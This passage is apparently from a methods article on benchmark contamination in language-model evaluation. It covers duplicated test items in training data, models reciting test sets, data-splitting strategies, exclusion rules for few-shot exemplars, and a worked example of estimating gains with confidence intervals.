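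The search also found exact copies. Olmo's developers report a score on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, but at least 49.5% of those puzzles were in the reinforcement-learning data. (The developers have since corrected this.) Olmo's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the puzzles is the likely reason. But the model can't have memorised all the copied puzzles, or it would have scored at least 49.5%. Reinforcement learning usually uses the stored answer to grade the model's attempt, not as text for the model to imitate, which may explain why the copies helped so little.

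### Training on reworded test items

Finding a duplicate in a corpus doesn't show that it raised a score. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on scores by training on reworded test items in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*. They used a language model such as GPT-4 to rewrite each item, checked whether a filter could still match it to the original, and rewrote it again if the filter could.

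| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Translation raised MMLU scores almost as much as rewording did. The same model scored 80.9 on the English originals after training on Chinese versions of the questions and options.

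These gains are far too large to be noise, but they are also larger than a developer would cause by accident. Yang, Chiang and colleagues reworded the entire test set and, for MMLU, trained on the reworded version 16 times. On MMLU and GSM8K, they also gave the original model five exemplars and the trained model none. Because they held out no test items from training, we can't tell from the scores whether the models had memorised particular answers or had become better at that kind of question.

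### Half seen, half unseen

Spiesberger and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish memorisation from broader improvement. They split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. If the model only memorises, its score should rise only on the half whose duplicates it saw. They also tested it on a related benchmark, where a gain would suggest a broader improvement.

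The training data contained either exact copies or new semantic duplicates of benchmark items, along with step-by-step solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. From MuSR, the researchers used 250 murder mysteries, each with two suspects, that a program and a language model wrote from a tree of facts. They made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same tree, sometimes after changing branches that don't affect who the murderer is. For MBPP they wrote new Python solutions, and for ZebraLogic they paraphrased the puzzles, reordered the clues or replaced categories such as colours with shapes.

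Each pair in the table gives accuracy on the seen half, then on the unseen half. The MuSR duplicates are those with the most changed branches, and the ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrases.

| Further training on | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 / 87.9 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
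| Closest corpus items that were not duplicates | 68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, and training on exact copies helped no more than training on new stories. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the unseen half, because the model had seen no version of those mysteries. It seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery, partly from Claude's solutions. When GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, wrote the solutions instead, accuracy reached only about 82%.

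The pattern was different on MBPP. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the seen half and by only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the related benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This gain is bigger than the one on MBPP, so the model may simply have become better at writing Python.

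On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but paraphrases made little difference. Duplicates that combined all three kinds of change lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. These results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in Olmo's training data, including many in the "unseen" half.

### Close items that were not duplicates

The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on whether similarity amounts to leakage. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on the corpus items with the highest cosine similarity to the benchmark, leaving out the duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP, and fell by 14 points on ZebraLogic, where most of the close matches were much easier puzzles. They conclude that a shared topic does not explain the gains from duplicates. An audit that counts every training item above a similarity threshold as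 leakage would therefore include many items that don't raise the score.

But the control doesn't show that only duplicates matter. For MuSR, even the closest corpus items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual check found no problems like MuSR's among them, so the control tested text that was not very similar. The unseen half is a better test of close items that are not duplicates, because the model had trained on 125 other murder mysteries of the same kind. Accuracy on that half rose by over 20 points.

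MBPP has much closer neighbours in the corpus, so its control is more informative. However, the 2.4-point gain there has a standard error of almost 5 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so it doesn't rule out a gain as large as the 7.2 points from semantic duplicates. Solution quality may also explain part of the difference, since Spiesberger and colleagues describe adding Claude's solutions to the duplicates, while the corpus items may have kept their original answers. A run on newly generated mysteries that duplicate no test item, with solutions by Claude, would show how much duplication itself contributes.

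The MuSR result also shows that comparing overlap and no-overlap subsets can miss the effect of duplicates. The duplicates in the training data raised scores by more than 20 points on both halves, to 87.5% on the seen half and 87.9% on the unseen half. In the earlier notation, D and R rose together, so the difference between them was close to zero. An auditor who found every duplicate and compared the two halves might conclude that the duplicates had no effect.

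Whether those points count as inflation depends on whether the model also improved at related tasks, and the evidence on that is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, a set of harder detective stories. Olmo scored 28% on it before the training, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, and about the same afterwards. A model could get somewhat better at detective reasoning without scoring higher on a test this hard. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions and no logic puzzles. HumanEval was the only one of the three related benchmarks that closely resembled the benchmark it was paired with and was neither too hard nor too easy, and semantic duplicates did raise the score on it. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the flat scores are only weak evidence against transfer. The finding that duplicates help on unseen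 items of the same benchmark is therefore much better supported than the claim that this learning is shallow.

### A dose closer to real training

Training a model only on benchmark duplicates is unrealistic. For a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are. For a given MBPP problem, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, which gives an estimate of 4 in 10,000 texts (0.4 × 0.001).

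They then applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo's later training data. Each training set had 10,000 examples. One set was clean, and the others replaced 500 of the clean examples with either four semantic duplicates or four exact copies of each mystery in the seen half. The table gives accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
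| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points for all three models. The Olmo result is the weakest. The clean and contaminated versions did not differ after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%, which is about what guessing would achieve with two suspects per story.

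Whether the experiment used a realistic rate of duplicates is less clear. The search covered about 350 million texts, so a rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean about 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP problem. An appendix to the same paper puts the number between tens and one hundred. Both figures can be right if the lower one covers only duplicates among the few hundred candidates that the judge read. If it is the total, the true rate is more than a thousand times lower than the experiment's.

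MBPP also consists of short exercises that programmers often write about, so harder benchmarks probably have far fewer duplicates. Because every seen mystery had its four duplicates in the training data at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of that data. The experiment shows that a small share of benchmark-like material can raise a score by 10 points, but it doesn't show how often real training data contain that much.

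### Base models that recite their test sets

Some recent models write out test items themselves, so finding leaked items doesn't require a search of the corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. The models had to keep writing after their answer, as in the HumanEval run described earlier, and only complete matches counted. Each prompt contained three to eight exemplars, which were the same for every question in a task, and none of the leaked items appeared in the prompts.

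| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reciting test items that are not in the prompt is very strong evidence of contamination. ERNIE reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from a HumanEval problem that was not in its prompt. After one OpenBookQA question, it generated the next 15 test questions in order, 14 of them word for word, including the options and answers. A recitation rate of 0% doesn't show that a benchmark is clean, though, since a model may have learned from an item without being able to recite it.

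All four models in the study reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, including the two that recited little else, but this result needs an explanation other than memorization. Like WSC273, WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ slightly and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can write the other without having trained on it.

The study marks every leaked item wrong to limit how much these items contribute to a score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks then falls from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last among the four models, while DeepSeek loses only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is a lower limit, because a model could have solved some leaked items anyway, and it depends on what counts as a match. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but some different reference solutions. ERNIE's adjusted score is 3.7 on HumanEval and 78.7 on HumanEval+,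 so neither is a good estimate of its programming ability. The new ranking is equally uncertain, because the adjustment penalises the most contaminated model even for problems it could have solved.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between ways of choosing exemplars. ERNIE scores 100% on HumanEval in a standard evaluation, so nearest-neighbour exemplars could not raise its score. An evaluator who saw no gain might wrongly conclude that the exemplar pool contains no near-duplicates. Contamination raises D_random, which leaves less room for D_near to exceed it.

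Exemplars may encourage a model to recite test items from its training data, because they repeat the benchmark's format. HumanEval has no training set, so its exemplars in this study were the first three test problems. Every run used to test for recitation included exemplars, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

Models trained from a base model can inherit the problem. Baidu's announcement page, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (November 2026), offers the model as "a clean research baseline" for comparing training methods, where "clean" means that it has had no training after pretraining. A researcher who starts from this model could mistake better recall of memorised answers for better reasoning on OpenBookQA or GSM8K.

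### How the two routes differ

A near-duplicate in the prompt affects only the question that follows it, but a training item changes weights that the model uses for every question, which is how 125 duplicated mysteries could improve accuracy on 125 others. The amount of exposure needed also differs. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a single identical exemplar was usually enough to make GPT-J repeat a wrong label. Spiesberger and colleagues trained each model on four exact copies of every seen mystery, five times over. Those 20 exposures brought Qwen3.5 to 99.5% accuracy on the seen half but Olmo only to 71.1%, compared with 56.3% after clean training.

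An exemplar always puts the question and its answer together, whereas training data may contain them in separate documents. *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters for tasks such as writing or summarising code. It compared how two models, LLaMA and StarCoder, performed on examples from their training data and on altered versions of those examples, such as ones with renamed variables. Contamination raised the models' BLEU scores by an average of 13% when the question and answer had appeared together in training. It made no significant difference when the training data contained only the question, only the answer, or both in different places.

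Later training can also weaken what a model learned from a duplicate. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on data that included test questions with their answers. Contamination raised its BLEU scores by an average of 54% when they tested it immediately, but the effect disappeared after they fine-tuned it on many other examples of the task. Hernández López and colleagues likewise found only small effects after updating all of a model's weights. Neither result shows that a large model would forget as easily. Later training does not make a near-duplicate in the prompt any less available to the model.

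A similar problem can also have different effects in the training data and in the prompt when its answer differs from the test problem's. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found a GSM8K test problem about Emil's age that has almost the same structure as a training problem about Diane's. The answer is 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. If Diane's problem were an exemplar, a model would get Emil's right by following its steps but wrong by copying its answer. Training on Diane's problem can teach the same steps, and the researchers leave open whether that should count as contamination.

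Memorised material can also lower a model's performance when a task changes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared 89 programming tasks with versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks. Some of the drop may be because the new versions were harder. But the paper also cites an experiment on a different benchmark in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a rule from the hidden tests after researchers had changed the task to contradict it. The model had learned the rule in training, so no choice of exemplars would have removed it.

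## How to control for similarity: splits, exclusion rules, baselines and reporting

Researchers can limit how closely test items resemble training items when they first split a dataset. The choice of split matters, for example, for systems that translate plain English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two students might ask "Who teaches MATH 456 next semester?" and "Who's the professor for next semester's CHEM 789?" Both questions need the same SQL query apart from the name of the course. The usual method, called a question split, assigns each question separately, so one of these may go in the training set and the other in the test set.

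Finegan-Dollak et al. (2018) compared this method with a query split in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*. They replaced the names and numbers in each query with variables, grouped the questions whose queries were then identical, and put each group entirely in the training, development or test set. The table gives the percentage of questions that a neural network and a template program translated correctly under each split. The template program is a kind of copy baseline that picks a query from the training set and fills in the names from the question.

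| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Neural network, question split | Neural network, query split | Template program, question split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advising (university courses) | 21.7 | 70 | 0 | 80 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 100 | 4 | 95 |
| ATIS (flights) | 5.6 | 51 | 32 | 46 |
| Scholar (research papers) | 4.2 | 59 | 5 | 52 |
| GeoQuery (US geography) | 3.6 | 71 | 20 | 57 |
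| Academic (research papers) | 1.1 | 81 | 74 | 0 |

The template program can't write a query it hasn't seen, so it scored 0% on every query split. On the question split, however, it beat the neural network on Advising and came close on three other datasets. The network also seems to have relied on stored queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues examined 705 of its answers on Advising's query split and found that 675 matched another query in the dataset except for the names, while only five were right. The network's accuracy on Academic hardly fell between the question split and the query split, partly because almost every question there has its own query, which makes the two splits nearly the same.

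Scores on a query split are less precise than you would expect from the number of questions. Advising has only 211 distinct queries, so 705 questions would typically cover about 33 of them, and the score depends heavily on which 33 are included.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting results on both the question split and the query split. If a dataset covers everything users will ask, the question split shows whether a system can handle different phrasings. The query split shows whether a system that has learned "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" can also find the courses that Professor Smith teaches on Fridays.

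### Splits by template, source, cluster and date

The strictness of a query split depends on which queries count as the same. A request for the rivers that cross Florida and a request for the cities in Alabama use different tables, so they count as different queries under Finegan-Dollak's rule. But both have the form "select a name from a table where a column equals a value". *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) describes a stricter template split that also masks table and column names, which puts both requests on the same side of the split.

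Splitting by logical form is a looser rule than splitting by SQL query, and it can still put equivalent questions in both the training and test data. For example, "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different logical forms. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on ATIS and GeoQuery with a logical notation in place of SQL, the choice of split made little difference.

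A test set can also deliberately mix familiar and unfamiliar items. In the specialised databases of *TrustSQL* (2024), three quarters of the SQL structures in the test set also occur in the training set. An evaluator can therefore train a system once and score it separately on familiar and unfamiliar structures.

A split by source puts all data from one origin in either the training set or the test set. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes a database split, in which a model sees none of the test databases during training. Zeng and colleagues went further and left out a whole collection of databases at a time, as in their BEAVER experiment. On LiveSQLBench-Large, training on every collection raised the share of relevant tables in the top ten results from 59.1% to 74.1%. Training without LiveSQLBench-Large still raised it to 69.3%, about two thirds of the gain.

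If a dataset has no record of sources, an evaluator can group items by similarity. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a free software library with 31 methods of splitting data. Its cluster split embeds the items, clusters the vectors, and assigns each whole cluster to either the training or the test set. On five text-classification datasets, this lowered a simple classifier's accuracy by 4.5 to 13.4 points compared with a random split. The library also has a milder method that keeps only near-duplicates together.

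Test items that differ from the training data are not always harder. One method split the film reviews in SST-2 so that a program could tell training sentences from test sentences almost perfectly, yet the sentiment classifier's accuracy did not fall. The two sets differed mainly in sentence length, which had little effect on judging whether a review was positive.

A split by date tests a system on text written after its training data. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) used one in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* to test RETRO, a language model that looks up similar passages in a database while it predicts text. They chose Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited months after the database was complete, and removed those that overlapped strongly with the training data, because new pages can repeat old text. RETRO predicted the remaining articles better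 than ordinary models of similar size did. Topics and language also change over time, so a lower score on a date split may reflect that change instead of the loss of near-duplicates.

### The dispute over random splits

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, argued that researchers should use randomly generated splits instead of all using the same fixed split for years. They retested nine programs that label words by part of speech. They could reproduce the published results on the standard split, but some of the rankings did not hold reliably on new random splits.

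In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits also make systems look too good. They compared random splits with adversarial ones, which use a group of neighbouring items as the test set and everything else as the training set. They then tested the same kinds of model on new data from similar sources. Each score in the table is the share of a simple baseline's errors that the model avoided, except in the last row, which gives the size of the model's error.

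| Task | Random split | Adversarial split | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translations (lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

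Random splits overstated performance on new data in all seven tasks. Adversarial splits overstated it in four tasks and understated it in three, but their estimates were closer than those from random splits in five. Because both kinds of split overstated performance in four tasks, their scores can't be treated as upper and lower limits.

Near-duplicates explain only part of these gaps. For headlines, emojis and news, the new data were also more recent. For the swapped words, the original and new sentences came from different collections of books, which may differ in style.

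The two papers address different problems. Repeating a random split shows whether a ranking depends on the particular split. But every random split of a dataset leaves about the same share of test items with a near-duplicate in training, so averaging over many splits makes the score more precise without removing the overestimate. Random splits can also rank systems differently from new data. Søgaard and colleagues found that removing one component from their part-of-speech labeller lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on new data from 0.927 to 0.930.

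They prefer several independent test sets, with several biased splits as the fallback. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) argue more moderately, in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A random split alone is weak evidence for a claim about performance on new questions. Reporting results for both a random split and a split by source or cluster at least shows how much the score depends on the choice of split.

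### Removing near-duplicates from the exemplar pool

Most evaluators use a benchmark whose split is already fixed, but they can still keep near-duplicates out of the prompt if they control the exemplar pool. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Battle of the Large Language Models*, 2023) used the query splits to test language models on SQL with one or five exemplars. They drew the exemplars from the training side, so none contained the test item's query. This made some of their scores lower than in earlier work. Even so, a single exemplar raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GeoQuery from 15.4% to 42.3%, which shows that an exemplar can help a great deal without supplying the query.

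For other benchmarks, the evaluator can apply an exclusion rule to each test item:

1. Choose a similarity limit, τ.
2. For each test item, set aside every pool item whose similarity to it is τ or more.
3. Choose the k most similar of the remaining items as exemplars.
4. Repeat the test with several values of τ.

The number of exemplars stays the same because the next-closest items replace the excluded ones. An item excluded for one test question can still be used for others. For example, the training question about who voices Max is excluded only when the test question closely resembles it.

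A similarity limit that is too loose leaves near-duplicates in the prompt, but one that is too strict removes legitimate help. Suppose the pool also contains a question about who voices Goofy in the same film. The answer is a different actor, but the exemplar shows the model that such questions call for an actor's name. A strict limit might remove this exemplar and every other question about film voices, leaving exemplars about rivers and football. The score would then underestimate how well nearest-neighbour selection works on related but new questions.

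For classification tasks, the decision to exclude a similar item should depend only on its text, not on whether it has the same label as the test item. When there are only a few possible labels, excluding only similar items with the same label makes the test unfairly hard. Suppose a positive review has ten close neighbours, seven positive and three negative. Removing the positive ones leaves only negative exemplars, so a model that follows them will answer wrongly. This rule also uses the test label to choose the prompt.

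### Scores at different levels of overlap

Instead of choosing one limit, Borgeaud and colleagues measured RETRO's performance as a function of how much overlap they allowed. They proceeded as follows.

1. Cut the test text into chunks of at most 64 tokens.
2. Find the ten closest passages to each chunk in the training data.
3. Find the longest unbroken run of tokens, s, that the chunk shares with any of these passages, and divide it by the chunk's length, m. This gives the overlap r = s/m.
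4. Choose a limit α between 0 and 1, and keep only the chunks with r ≤ α.
5. Compute the score on those chunks, then repeat with other values of α.

The score is bits per byte:

bpb(α) = (bits the model needs to encode the kept chunks) / (bytes in those chunks).

A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits to encode it, so a lower score is better. At α = 1, the calculation covers the whole test set.

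Both RETRO and an ordinary model scored better on web text and Wikipedia articles as α rose. RETRO improved more, as expected of a model that can copy from retrieved passages. But RETRO was still ahead at α = 12.5%, where a 64-token chunk shares at most eight consecutive tokens with any retrieved passage. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that retrieval helps with more than copying, and that leakage explains only a modest part of the gain.

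*On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023) disagrees. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues rebuilt a small version of RETRO and sorted individual tokens, rather than chunks, by the length of the match with the retrieved text that ended at each token. Retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens that did not occur in the retrieved passages, so all of the net improvement came from tokens that did. They conclude that RETRO gains almost exclusively by copying, even where the overlap is short.

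Their result weakens the original argument, because a chunk with no shared run longer than eight tokens can still contain many shorter matches. But it doesn't prove that the model only copies. A token counts as a match if it appears anywhere in the retrieved passages, so common words and the main terms of a topic will often match. A model that used the passages to work out what the text was about would improve on many of the same tokens. The small model also had only about 2.5% as much data as the original.

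The RETRO paper also shows how a larger database can expose leakage that a filter missed. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more to a test document, then tested a version of RETRO on Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, was 20.3 with 1% of the database, 15.0 with 10% and 3.9 with all of it. They attribute the very low last figure partly to overlap that the filter missed.

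An evaluator can plot the same kind of curve for few-shot prompts, replacing r with the similarity of the closest exemplar. But each point on the curve covers different test items, which may differ in difficulty. The exclusion rule avoids this problem because it changes the exemplars and keeps the test items the same.

### Comparisons to run

A score with nearest-neighbour exemplars is hard to interpret alone. Each of the following runs uses the same model and test items.

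| Run | Result to look for | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exemplars (zero-shot) | As good as nearest-neighbour selection | The model doesn't need exemplars, or has memorised the test items |
| The same fixed exemplars for every item | As good as nearest-neighbour selection | Exemplars help by showing the task and format, and similarity adds little |
| Random exemplars, several draws | Worse than nearest-neighbour selection | Similarity helps, perhaps through near-duplicates |
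| Copy baseline | Close to the model's score on some group of items | Those items reveal little about what the model adds |
| Nearest neighbours with altered answers | The model gives the altered answers | The model is copying |
| Several pool sizes, with and without exclusion | The score rises with pool size only without exclusion | The larger pool helps by supplying near-duplicates |

The evaluator should replace the exemplar's answer with a plausible wrong one of the same type, such as another actor's name, and count how often the model returns that wrong answer. A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence of copying, since a false exemplar may confuse a model in other ways. If the prompt contains several near-duplicates, the evaluator should change all their answers, because the correct ones might otherwise outweigh the false one.

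If the score rises with pool size even when the rule excludes near-duplicates, more loosely similar examples are probably helping too. That would be good evidence that retrieval is useful for new questions.

### What to report

Conference checklists cover only part of this information. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 257 papers on evaluation, listed 22 recurring concerns, and compared them with the checklists that authors complete for ACL and NeurIPS, two leading research venues. The ACL checklist addresses eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist six. Both have items on training and test splits and on statistical uncertainty, but neither has one on the choice between random and adversarial test data.

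Authors could describe their split by giving the size of each set, which would not show whether the sets contain near-duplicates. A paper that uses nearest-neighbour selection should also report:

- the size and origin of the exemplar pool
- the encoder, the number of exemplars and their order
- any exclusion rule and its limit
- the share of test items at each level of similarity, with separate scores
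- the scores with random exemplars on the same items.

Publishing the prompts and the result for each item would let others apply a different similarity limit later. Larson and Shah recommend reporting the score on a random split alongside the score on any other split, together with the method, its settings and the random seeds. They warn that having 31 methods makes it easy to choose one that makes a model look better or worse. Even within one method, varying the number of clusters between 5 and 200 changed the drop in accuracy by a median of 15.9 points.

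### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 test questions from a library's help desk and a pool of 20,000 answered questions. An evaluator wants to know how much nearest-neighbour selection helps with new questions.

1. Before running any model, fix the encoder, the number of exemplars and the similarity bands.
2. Compute each test question's cosine similarity to its closest pool question, and sort the test questions into bands.
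3. Read 50 pairs from each band to learn what the numbers mean. In this example, 46 of the 50 pairs at 0.90 or above ask the same question. The count is 21 from 0.80 to 0.90, 2 from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0 below that.
4. Run the copy baseline, random exemplars and nearest-neighbour exemplars on all 2,000 questions.
5. Run nearest-neighbour selection again without pool questions that have a similarity of 0.80 or more to the test question.
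6. Compute the gain over random exemplars in each band, with a 95% confidence interval.

Both methods answer the same questions, so the interval depends on the questions where only one of them is right. If b is the number that only nearest-neighbour selection gets right, c the number that only random selection gets right, and n the number of questions in the band, then

gain = (b − c) / n, and

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

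In the top band, b is 120, c is 12 and n is 400. The gain is 27 points with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 95% interval (27 ± 1.96 × 2.5) is 22 to 32 points.

| Similarity to closest pool question | Questions | Copy baseline | Random | Nearest neighbours | Gain in points (95% interval) | Nearest neighbours below 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 or more | 400 | 82% | 60% | 87% | 27.0 (22.0 to 32.0) | 64% |
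| 0.80 to 0.90 | 300 | 38% | 55% | 65% | 10.0 (4.8 to 15.2) | 58% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 800 | 6% | 50% | 53% | 3.0 (0.1 to 5.9) | 53% |
| Below 0.60 | 500 | 1% | 47% | 46% | −1.0 (−4.6 to 2.6) | 46% |
| All | 2,000 | 25% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 7.9 (5.9 to 9.8) | 54.2% |

The top band contains a fifth of the questions but accounts for 108 of the 157 extra correct answers. With the exclusion rule, the overall gain falls from 7.9 points to 2.2 (interval 0.3 to 4.1). Results in the last two bands don't change, because no pool question is above the similarity limit for any question in them.

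The 2.2-point gain may underestimate the benefit for new questions. In the second band, 29 of the 50 pairs the evaluator read were not duplicates, so the rule also removed exemplars that were merely related. Suppose a limit of 0.90 gives an overall score of 56.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. That gain is probably an overestimate, since some duplicates remain. The evaluator could reasonably report that nearest-neighbour selection adds about 2 to 4.5 points on questions without a duplicate in the pool, and that both ends of this range are subject to sampling error.

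The table uses a single random draw of exemplars for simplicity, but a real test should average the results over several draws. The intervals also assume that the test questions are independent. If many questions repeat one another, the evaluator should group the repeats and resample whole groups. This usually gives wider intervals.

Questions with no close match matter most for a claim about new questions, but there may be too few of them to settle it. In the lowest similarity band, the two methods differed on 85 of 500 questions, or 17%. At that rate, narrowing the 95% confidence interval to ±2 points would take about 1,600 questions (1.96² × 0.17 / 0.02²).
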